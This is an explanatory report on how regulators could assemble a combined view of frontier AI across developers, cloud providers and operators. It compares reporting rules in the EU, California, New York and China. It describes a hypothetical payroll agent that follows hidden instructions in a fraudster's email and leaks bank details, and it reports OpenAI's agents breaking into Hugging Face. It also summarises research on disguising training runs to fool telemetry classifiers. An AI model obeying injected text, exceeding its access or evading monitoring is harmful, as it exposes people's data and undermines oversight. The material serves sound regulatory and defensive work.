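# How a regulator can build a combined view of frontier AI across developers and cloud providers

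## What would a combined view of frontier AI show, and why does no company have it?

A combined view of frontier AI is a regulator's single record, covering all companies, of which models run where, at what scale, under which safeguards and with what incidents. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. A few companies train these models, and thousands of others rent them out, build products on them or test them. Each company keeps records for its own purposes, such as billing or security. None can demand the others' records, so a combined view exists only if a public body assembles it.

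Governments have begun to ask for some of the information a combined view would need. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump set up in October 2026, called incident reporting by AI companies a central priority for the group, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Some jurisdictions already require reports of certain incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies as largely deciding how, when and what to report. Any better reporting rule has to be based on which parties hold which information.

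### The parties

The developer trains a model and controls its release, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A cloud provider rents out computing capacity and often also sells access to other companies' models. An operator is a business or public body that runs a product or service on a model it did not train: the language-learning company Duolingo became one when it built an application on OpenAI's GPT-4. An evaluation contractor is an outside firm that tests models for developers. Then there is the affected outsider, who may have no contract with any of these companies and suffers harm anyway, for instance a firm whose servers an AI agent breaks into. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools.)

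One company can hold several of these roles. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. A regulator who asks Amazon for records therefore has to specify which role the request covers.

Outsiders cannot easily find out who supplies whom, either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) may be the most thorough attempt. It started from 36 model providers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract every business relationship from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting network covers about 9,700 organisations. But public documents leave out private deals, and the network is densest around the large model providers where the search began, so a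 small operator with an unannounced contract may not appear.

### Four ways to run a model

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs its own service. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and provides the application, so one company fills three roles, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. Operators can also buy access from the developer by connecting their own software to its servers. Even then, a cloud provider may be involved, because developers often rent the servers.

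A customer can also buy access through a cloud provider's model marketplace, using its existing cloud account. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. This route brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which took the figures from the company's share prospectus. These figures cover only one developer's revenue, and the route's share of use could be higher or lower. Still, a regulator who asked only about Anthropic's own service would miss roughly half the business. How much Anthropic itself knows about that half depends on its terms with each cloud provider.

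Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable machines can run it. If the user rents those machines from a cloud provider, a host still handles the requests, but there is no host if the user owns them. Stein and colleagues expected the hosts of such models to be so small and scattered that nobody could easily collect usage data at scale. The developer may know no more than anyone else about how the model is used. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern models while they run, warns that oversight built only on the big cloud providers misses this use.

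Finally, a developer can use a model only inside its own company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment. They distinguish it from development because the system is already doing useful work, such as writing code or designing experiments, but only for the organisation that made it. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards. Companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market because users complain, researchers probe it and competitors take it apart, but they have none of these sources for internal use. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because oversight requires information that companies can be compelled to disclose only through oversight.

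The same model can run in several of these ways at once, with different safeguards in each.

### Who can see what

What a party can see depends on its role in these arrangements. The table shows the normal case, but a contract, a privacy promise or a court order can change any cell.

| Party | Customer identity | Prompts and outputs | Computation used | Safeguards switched on | Harm outside the system |
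|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own service or inside its company | Account holders and staff, but not an operator's users | Yes, within its privacy promises | Yes | Its own, but rarely those an operator adds | Only what logs suggest or people report |
| Developer, through a cloud marketplace | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | At most a total, from usage or payment data | Those built into the model | Little, unless someone passes word on |
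| Developer, after releasing weights | No | No | No | Those it built in, which users may have removed | Only what becomes public |
| Cloud provider | The account that pays | Passes through its machines, but customers expect privacy | Yes | Those it runs on its own platform | Little, unless someone complains |
| Operator | Its own users | Yes, for its own application | Its own bill | Its own additions | Often, through its users |
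| Evaluation contractor | No | Only in its own tests | Only in its own tests | The set-up it received for testing | Only harm its tests cause |
| Affected outsider | No | No | No | No | Its own harm, often without the cause |

A cloud provider knows the operator that pays it, and the operator knows its users, but no one in the chain necessarily knows everyone else. The operator and the cloud provider both receive prompts and outputs, but Stein and colleagues point out that operators and users expect the provider not to look at them. Providers may still process the data anonymously to watch for misuse.

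Cloud providers see computation most clearly. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing data and basic hardware readings would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computation the job has used. The same data could not show what text the model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. To learn that, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

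Safeguards are also hard to observe because they come in layers. One layer is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a company places ahead of whatever the user types. Several companies along the chain can each add one, and *Position is Power* (2025) finds that each company can see only its own, although together they shape what the model does. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds, say, a recruitment tool on another company's language model must itself show that the tool complies with the law, yet it gets less documentation about the model than the authorities do, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). The Act leaves the two companies to close that gap by written agreement.

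Harm is what the best-equipped parties see least well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, come to light only when affected people report them. It cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents occurred in running services, where monitoring is strongest, so the figure is little direct evidence about harm to outsiders. Monitors are unlikely, though, to catch more of what happens outside the servers than of what happens on them.

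Pooling all of this information would still miss some risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes knowledge of risks as siloed between the companies in the chain, probably because of commercial confidentiality, and adds that risks can also arise from how their components interact. Nobody knows about risks of this second kind until the system is in use.

### The four questions

A combined view must show which models run where, at what scale, and under which safeguards, as well as what has gone wrong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar list for developers, who would report on development and deployment, risks and harms (including near misses), and mitigations. Once cloud providers and operators report as well, location and scale need separate questions, because several companies hold parts of each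 answer and someone has to add them up.

To know which models run where, a regulator needs a list of model versions and the services, marketplaces and internal uses in which each one runs. A product name is not enough, because two applications labelled with the same name may run different versions. A company could also lie about which model it is running, which Ansari counts among the threats a regulator must plan for.

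Scale means how much a model is used, which the legal thresholds don't measure. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps), and that total stays the same however many people later use the model. Ansari adds that training computation is an imperfect guide even to what a model can do. In his illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts at each answer. To learn about actual use, Stein and colleagues suggest asking hosts for the total volume of requests they process, broken down by industry and region, and asking operators what their applications are for and which tools the model can access.

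A record that lists safeguards by model will mislead, because safeguards can differ between deployments of the same model. For example, a company may offer the public a version that refuses dangerous requests while keeping a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse them, for internal use. The record also needs dates, because components and configurations in AI supply chains can change while a system is running, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes.

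Information about what has gone wrong is scattered across many sources. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, firms that agents had breached and government testers. Legal thresholds for reporting also differ, so the same event can be treated differently from place to place. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while officials in California said the event did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

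### Collecting, verifying and reconciling

A regulator who wants these answers has to collect reports, verify them, and reconcile them. Verifying a report means checking whether it is true, using evidence its author does not control. Reconciling reports means matching those from different sources that cover the same model or event, and resolving their differences.

The literature separates reporting from verification. Heim and colleagues treat keeping records, verifying them and reporting to the authorities as distinct functions of a cloud provider. They warn that what companies report about themselves may become less reliable as the incentive to obscure results grows. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see the same separation in California's frontier AI law, under which companies design and disclose their safety practices and public bodies get the power to check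 the claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) assigns the checking to outside auditors with secure access to information that companies do not publish.

None of this shows whether two reports concern the same thing. An auditor can confirm that a developer's report and an operator's report are both accurate without realizing that they describe the same event. Reports can also seem to corroborate each other when they share a source. If a cloud provider copies a model's safety description from the developer's documents, the two reports will match, but the match isn't independent evidence that the description is accurate.

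### One event, three reports

In a hypothetical case, developer A sells a model called A-5 through its own service and through clouds B and C. Operator D, a payroll company, uses A-5 on cloud B to run an agent that reads clients' emails and updates their records. On 3 March, a fraudster sends an email containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them and forwards the bank details of 400 employees to an outside address. A, B and D each later send the regulator a report.

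| | Operator D | Cloud B | Developer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date given | 3 March, when the data left | 5 March, when B's monitoring flagged the account | 9 March, when B's notice reached A |
| Model name | "A-5", as on D's contract | "a5-feb-b", as in B's catalogue | "A-5.2", A's internal version number |
| Severity | High: 400 people's bank details exposed | Low: misuse of one account, now suspended | Medium: a safeguard against hidden instructions failed |

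Every line in the table is true. Each company dated the event by when it found out or by the only time it could establish. Each used the model name from its own files and graded the severity of the part it could see. B never read the emails, and A may not know who D is. A regulator with no further information would reasonably log three incidents involving three different models.

That is the double counting. Now suppose that the same weakness caused two more leaks that month, in applications on cloud C whose operators have not noticed, and that inside A's offices an engineer stopped an agent just before it did the same thing. No rule obliges A to report that near miss, and it does not. The number of reports on the regulator's desk is then

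*R = N − m + d*

where *N* is the number of events, *m* the number that nobody reported, and *d* the number of surplus reports on events already in the file. Here *N* is 4, *m* is 3 and *d* is 2, which gives 3 reports. A diligent official who spots the duplicates will cut the count to 1, further from the truth than before. And if near misses do not count, the true figure is 3, and the uncorrected total is right by luck, with every entry after the first one wrong. Matching reports can bring *d* down to zero. It can do nothing about *m*, which is a matter of completeness, that is, whether companies reported everything they should have.

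Usage figures go wrong in the same way. Suppose that each day A-5 handles 50 billion tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) on A's own service, 30 billion on cloud B, 20 billion on cloud C, and 25 billion for A's internal use. The true total is 125 billion. A reports only the usage it is paid for, which is 100 billion. B and C report their 30 billion and 20 billion, and D reports the 4 billion that its application used on B. The reports add up to 154 billion. Removing the overlaps leaves 100 billion, which is still too low because no one reported A's internal use.

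The same thing happens in real data. In the search tool that Cen and colleagues built, one business relationship can appear once for every document that mentions it. Their count of organisations falls from about 9,700 to 4,520 when they filter out those that seldom appear, and some of the ones removed are presumably the small operators a regulator would want to find. There are also no agreed rules for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many and how to count harm from a single model across many separate deployments. The leaks on clouds B and C could be counted as three incidents or as one faulty safeguard in A-5.

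Duplicate reports are most common where several companies monitor the same traffic, as on a cloud marketplace, while gaps are most common where only one company monitors use, as inside a developer's offices, or where none does, as on privately owned machines running released weights. A regulator who added up the reports would conclude that marketplaces were the most dangerous place to run a model, largely because more companies monitor them.

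## What do developers report to regulators as a matter of routine?

Developers send regulators some information at each release or on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has gone wrong. The EU, California, New York and China have the main rules requiring this, and other jurisdictions require less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions in the study were in binding law.

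### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies have additional duties if their model has "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

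Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model has crossed that threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which is the closest thing the EU has to a register of frontier models. It can also add models below the threshold. One ground is reach, which the Act presumes when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. However, EU law sets no schedule for reporting user numbers.

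Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act lists its contents, including the model's architecture, the computation and energy used in training, the release date and the methods of distribution. Developers hand over this file only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. Operators who build on the model can also request documentation. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must answer such requests within 14 days and keep old versions for ten years, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model carries systemic risk.

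The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office a safety framework for the company and a model report for each model with systemic risk.

The framework explains how the company identifies systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and review the framework every 12 months. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. It covers how the company has used the model and expects others to use it, which versions are on the market or in use, and how the safeguards differ between versions. The company then sends an update at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions, such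 as when the model has not changed.

The Code's filing covers safeguards more fully than any other routine filing in the four jurisdictions, but only signatories commit to submitting it. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in 2025. A company that hasn't signed must still satisfy the Act, but it can design its own documents to do so. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

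### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties.

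The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a start-up that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, however capable its model was.

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Under the codified text on Counsel Stack, a developer can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies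 already publish with a new model. This saves the company from writing everything twice, but officials then have to find the same facts in documents that each company arranges differently.

Developers post the framework and the transparency report on their own websites. The only routine filing that goes directly to a California agency covers internal use of frontier models. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that chooses another schedule tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

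### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has changed considerably since Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025. She complained in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and said she had agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

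The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law closely, with the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds and the same contents for the transparency report. The frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. However, New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while the California Legislature's digest of SB 53 refers only to how the developer "approaches" them.

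Large developers must also send New York a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months. They need the state's agreement to follow a different schedule, while California does not require such agreement. The summaries go to DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services, and the department asks for them within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

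New York has also created a register of developers. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to sign up. The statute, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces, lists what they must submit:

- the company's legal and trading names;
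- its main address and any offices in New York;
- its principal owners, which for a private company means anyone holding 5% or more;
- three contacts, at least one of whom answers official inquiries.

Developers renew the registration every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any other important detail changes. DIGIT publishes the list of registrants without their contacts.

None of those items concerns a model, so once the register is complete, officials will be able to look up who owns a developer but not which models it has released. New York could probably ask for a list of models and the services that offer them without passing another law, because the statute also requires registrants to supply whatever else the office asks for, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rule-making power as broad.

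### China

China already runs a central register of generative AI services and the models behind them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers most chatbots, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

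A company offering its own model makes a full filing through the regulator's provincial office, with a security assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. An operator whose application calls a model already on file completes a simpler registration with the provincial office. The regulator publishes each filed service's name, company, province, filing number and date. It counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024.

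Operators must also show users the name and filing number of the model they rely on. This is the most useful part for a combined view because it lets an official start from an application, such as a chatbot, and find out whose model it runs on. No routine filing in the EU, California or New York links applications to models in this way.

The register covers only part of the market, because the Measures exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. This leaves out internal use and many business tools. The public entries don't include user numbers or request volumes. Much of the assessment concerns what the service might output, such as banned political content or discriminatory text, so it is weaker evidence about capabilities such as carrying out a cyberattack.

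### The filings side by side

| | Who is covered | What the developer files | How often | With whom | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice that a model meets the threshold; technical documentation | Notice within two weeks; documentation on request | Commission and its AI Office | List of models with systemic risk; summary of training content |
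| EU, under the Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Safety framework; model report | Framework on adoption and update, with a yearly review; report at release, then updates | AI Office | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; transparency report; summaries of internal-use risk | Framework reviewed yearly; report at release; summaries every three months or as the developer schedules | Own website; summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Framework and transparency report, with redactions |
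| New York | Same thresholds as California | Same documents as California, plus registration | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule; registration every two years | Own website; summaries and registration to DIGIT | Framework and report, with redactions; list of registrants |
| China | Companies offering the public generative AI that could sway opinion | Security assessment and supporting material; simpler registration for applications on filed models | At launch | Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices | Service or model name, company, province, filing number, date |

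### Developer A's filings

Developer A, the fictional company that sells A-5 through its own service and through clouds B and C, would have a lot to report to regulators. In this example, A is American, has $6 billion in yearly revenue, has signed the Code of Practice, offers nothing in China, and plans to train A-5 with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Developer A's training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP about a thirtieth of the way through. A knows this when it approves the plan, so it has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. It sends the AI Office its framework before release and the model report by release day. On release day it also publishes a system card that serves as its transparency report for both California and New York. It registers with New York, listing its owners and contacts. Every three months it sends both states a summary of its conclusions about the risks of using its models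 internally.

From these reports, officials know that A-5 exists, when it came out and what A intends it for. The model report should also list A-5.2 among the versions. Their best information on where the model runs is the "methods of distribution" entry in the EU documentation, if the AI Office has asked for it. A could probably satisfy that entry by writing that customers reach A-5 through its own service and through cloud marketplaces. A does not have to mention that cloud B lists the model as "a5-feb-b", say in which countries B's servers run it, or name operator D, the payroll company.

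No routine filing in the EU, California or New York requires A to report that A-5 handles 125 billion tokens a day, or to report any of the four amounts that make up that total. The only measure of scale on file is the training computation. A might volunteer usage figures in the part of the model report that covers how people use the model, but another developer could fill that part with a paragraph about coding and customer service.

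Officials learn much more about the safeguards that A built in. The filings won't cover the filter that cloud B runs on its own platform or the restrictions that D wrote into its payroll agent, because neither B nor D files anything. The New York State Senate's text defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a helpful-only version that A keeps in-house needs no transparency report. The AI Office may learn about that version through the model report, which covers versions in use as well as versions on sale. For internal use, New York and California have only the quarterly summaries.

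Those summaries may contain little detail. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the statute doesn't prescribe what a summary contains. A could describe the risk as low without saying that its staff and agents put 25 billion tokens a day through the model, or that some of them use a version without refusals. It is debatable whether developers must file for a quarter with no new assessment, although the department's quarterly deadline suggests that New York expects them to.

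The EU would also know less if A had never released A-5. Under a recital of the AI Act, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights.

As for what has gone wrong, A's routine filings contain little by design. Incident reports travel through separate channels with their own deadlines.

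### Why the filings do not merge

Combining California's filings with New York's would be close to clerical work, since many of the documents are the same. Adding the EU's and China's is much harder, and the trouble starts with which models are in the pile. Take three fictional models:

| Model | Computation used in training | EU systemic-risk notice | California and New York | China's register |
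|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-5, sold in Europe and America | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |
| A-5 Mini, a smaller model sold alongside it | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| A rival's chatbot, offered only in China | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |

An official who merged the lists and counted "frontier models" would get one, two or three, depending on which rule came first. A register built on California's threshold would also leave out a real company, the French developer Mistral, which falls below it on the published estimates that Schwab and colleagues used. Some experts would drop fixed thresholds entirely. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for computation, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off but leaves a register with no simple test for who must file.

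The EU and New York thresholds differ in what they count as well as in size. The AI Act's recitals include computation used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model). New York's text counts the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, and doesn't mention synthetic data. It also counts integer operations, whereas the EU counts only floating-point ones. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the training material, its total under the EU rules is 1.1 × 10²⁶. In New York, it could argue that its total is 9 × 10²⁵, just under the state's threshold.

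The word "model" causes a similar problem. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat anything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so A-5.1 and A-5.2 would normally share one EU entry. China's register may list a model once as a service and then list many applications that call it. A merged file would then hold one EU entry for A-5 and dozens of Chinese entries that all depend on one rival model. The rival would look far more widespread, even if A-5 had just as many applications.

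American transparency reports are due for each "substantially modified" version, which is yet another unit of reporting. New York's statute doesn't define the phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A might publish one report a year and treat everything in between as minor updates, while a competitor publishes a new report for every comparable change. If the competitor published five reports and A published one, a regulator couldn't tell from those counts whose models had changed more.

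Changes by outsiders are harder still. Suppose an operator takes a model with published weights, on which the developer spent 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and uses 2 × 10²⁴ more to adapt it. The Commission's guidelines make the operator responsible for a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original computation, which is 10²⁶ operations here, so the operator is far below the threshold. New York's definition adds fine-tuning to the original training run without clearly stating whether a different company inherits that total. National Law Review advises companies that fine-tune to look closely at whether the law covers them, which suggests the answer isn't obvious. The adapted model could appear as a new frontier model in New York's records but be absent from the EU's.

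Reports to two regulators on the same version of a model cover different risks. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident, such as an AI-run cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Schwab and colleagues note that the American category has no direct counterpart in EU law. A can therefore correctly report a "low" risk to Sacramento and a "high" one to Brussels for the same version.

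The definitions may also diverge over time. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model" every year, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. If California changes its definitions and New York does not, even the two sets of filings that now match will stop matching.

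New York and California have different rules on sharing these files with other government bodies. New York's office may choose to share developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California's equivalent clause, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers incident reports and employee reports but not those summaries, so California would need another legal basis to send them to New York.

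## What can cloud providers report, and can it confirm a developer's account?

Developer A tells regulators how much computation it used to train A-5, and so far A's report is their only evidence. If A rented the chips, its cloud provider has a separate record of the job for billing. Comparing the report with the billing record can expose a developer that claims to have trained a small model on a very large cluster. It is much less likely to expose a developer that leaves a quarter of its work out of the report.

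### What a provider records

Suppose A did most of A-5's training on 100,000 chips rented from cloud B for 90 days. B's billing system holds A's name and payment details, the type and number of chips, and the hours A had them. To spot faults, B's engineers also track how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them.

Heim and colleagues drew on providers' privacy policies and six interviews to list such records and judge whether a customer could distort them. (A cluster is a group of linked machines that can work on one job.)

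| Record | Examples | What it helps to establish | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Company name, billing address, internet addresses | Who is renting | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power drawn, traffic between machines | Whether the job trains or runs a model, and its size | Partly, at a cost in speed |
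| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | The same, more precisely | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | The program, the training text | What the model learned from, which tests the customer ran | Providers do not normally inspect it |

The cloud provider's bill is the hardest record to distort and also the least detailed. It shows that developer A had the use of 100,000 chips for 90 days, but not whether A used them to train one large model, train fifty small ones or answer customers' requests.

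### Telling training from running

To find out which, B has to look at how the machines behaved. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them steadily busy, move data between them in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A model that serves customers has to receive requests and send back answers, so its traffic looks different. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider ask the customer what a large job is for, compare the answer with the readings, and investigate if they don't match.

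The patterns that distinguish training from serving customers change as developers change how they train their models. Reinforcement learning probably already makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of the training run producing answers, much as it would for customers.

Heim and colleagues cited an earlier classifier that recognised AI jobs with 95% accuracy. They doubted that this was good enough, because a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In such studies, researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, whereas real customers' work would be more varied.

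Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, June 2026) ran a much harder test, using 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. None of these reveals the customer's code or data. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time, and it mislabelled 3.06% of other work as training.

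The researchers then tried to fool the classifier by disguising training in twenty broad ways over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. Against new disguises, it averaged 95.2%. The average fell to 92.2% when they included attackers who had studied how the classifier worked. Against those attackers alone, it caught between 43% and 87% of the training.

Even at the ordinary error rate, a provider that screened every customer would produce many false flags. If it screened 10,000 jobs that are not training and 20 that are, with one verdict on each, it would flag all or nearly all of the 20, plus about 306 of the others, so only one flag in sixteen would be correct. A regulator interested in frontier models can avoid most of these errors by starting with billing records. Few customers rent tens of thousands of chips, and the provider needs to screen only those customers.

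It is harder to know whether the results hold at that size, because Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight GPUs and A's cluster is 12,500 times bigger. They detected disguised training across several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time, probably because there is more traffic to disguise when chips work together, so disguised training may be easier to detect on larger clusters. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the readings, which is fair for a customer who rents machines that someone else monitors, but not for a developer with its own data centre.

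### Four roles, and a check on customers

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers in regulation. As securers, providers would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would log who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and compare customers' declared activities with how the machines were used. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. In many cases, the proposal would have providers keep the records themselves and hand them over only under existing legal powers.

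Record keeping is the easiest of these, since providers already do most of it. Providers can also close a customer's account, but they currently can't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues want verification and enforcement kept apart. A regulator has good reason to agree, because a customer that expects to lose access to chips if it fails a check will try harder to mislead whoever runs the check, and the provider would lose a large account.

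The most developed proposal is for identity checks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) adapted the laws that require banks to establish who their clients are. A customer whose total computation passed a threshold would have to identify its directors and ultimate owners and explain in general terms what it wanted the computing power for. The provider would verify the answers, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4. They expected the burden to be small because nearly all customers would fall far below or far above the threshold.

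Providers would issue internal warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end access at the threshold if the identity checks were incomplete. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and each of A's chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak but averages 40% of that. The warnings would come on days 15 and 24, and A would reach the threshold on day 29. A cautious provider that assumed the chips ran at full speed would calculate that A reached it on day 12. Chip hours show the maximum computation a customer could have used, not the amount it did use, so Egan and Heim are only partly right that total computation is easy to work out from them.

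For a combined view, the main benefit would be names that officials could match across companies, though they would need to do so carefully because definitions of an owner differ. Egan and Heim borrow a US Treasury definition that counts someone as an owner if they hold at least 25% of a company or have substantial control over it, while New York's register of developers starts at 5% for private companies. An investor with 10% of A might therefore appear in New York's file but not in cloud B's.

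A reporting scheme would need to be enforced. Egan and Heim write that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### The American attempt

The United States tried to obtain some of these records. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their cybersecurity measures and safety test results. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, on a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, had to report its existence and location. A's 100,000 chips come to exactly 10²⁰, so they would not have exceeded the threshold. Cloud providers were to identify foreign customers who trained frontier models and report them to the Department of Commerce.

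In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever the customer used the machines for. Heim and colleagues, who wanted checks only on the largest users, note that critics thought such a broad rule would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness.

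The department proposed a separate, permanent rule for reporting on 9 September 2024, after a pilot survey earlier that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the proposal. Developers of the most powerful models and computing clusters would have reported on their development work, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon. The announcement gave no thresholds, but the order had set initial ones, which the department could update.

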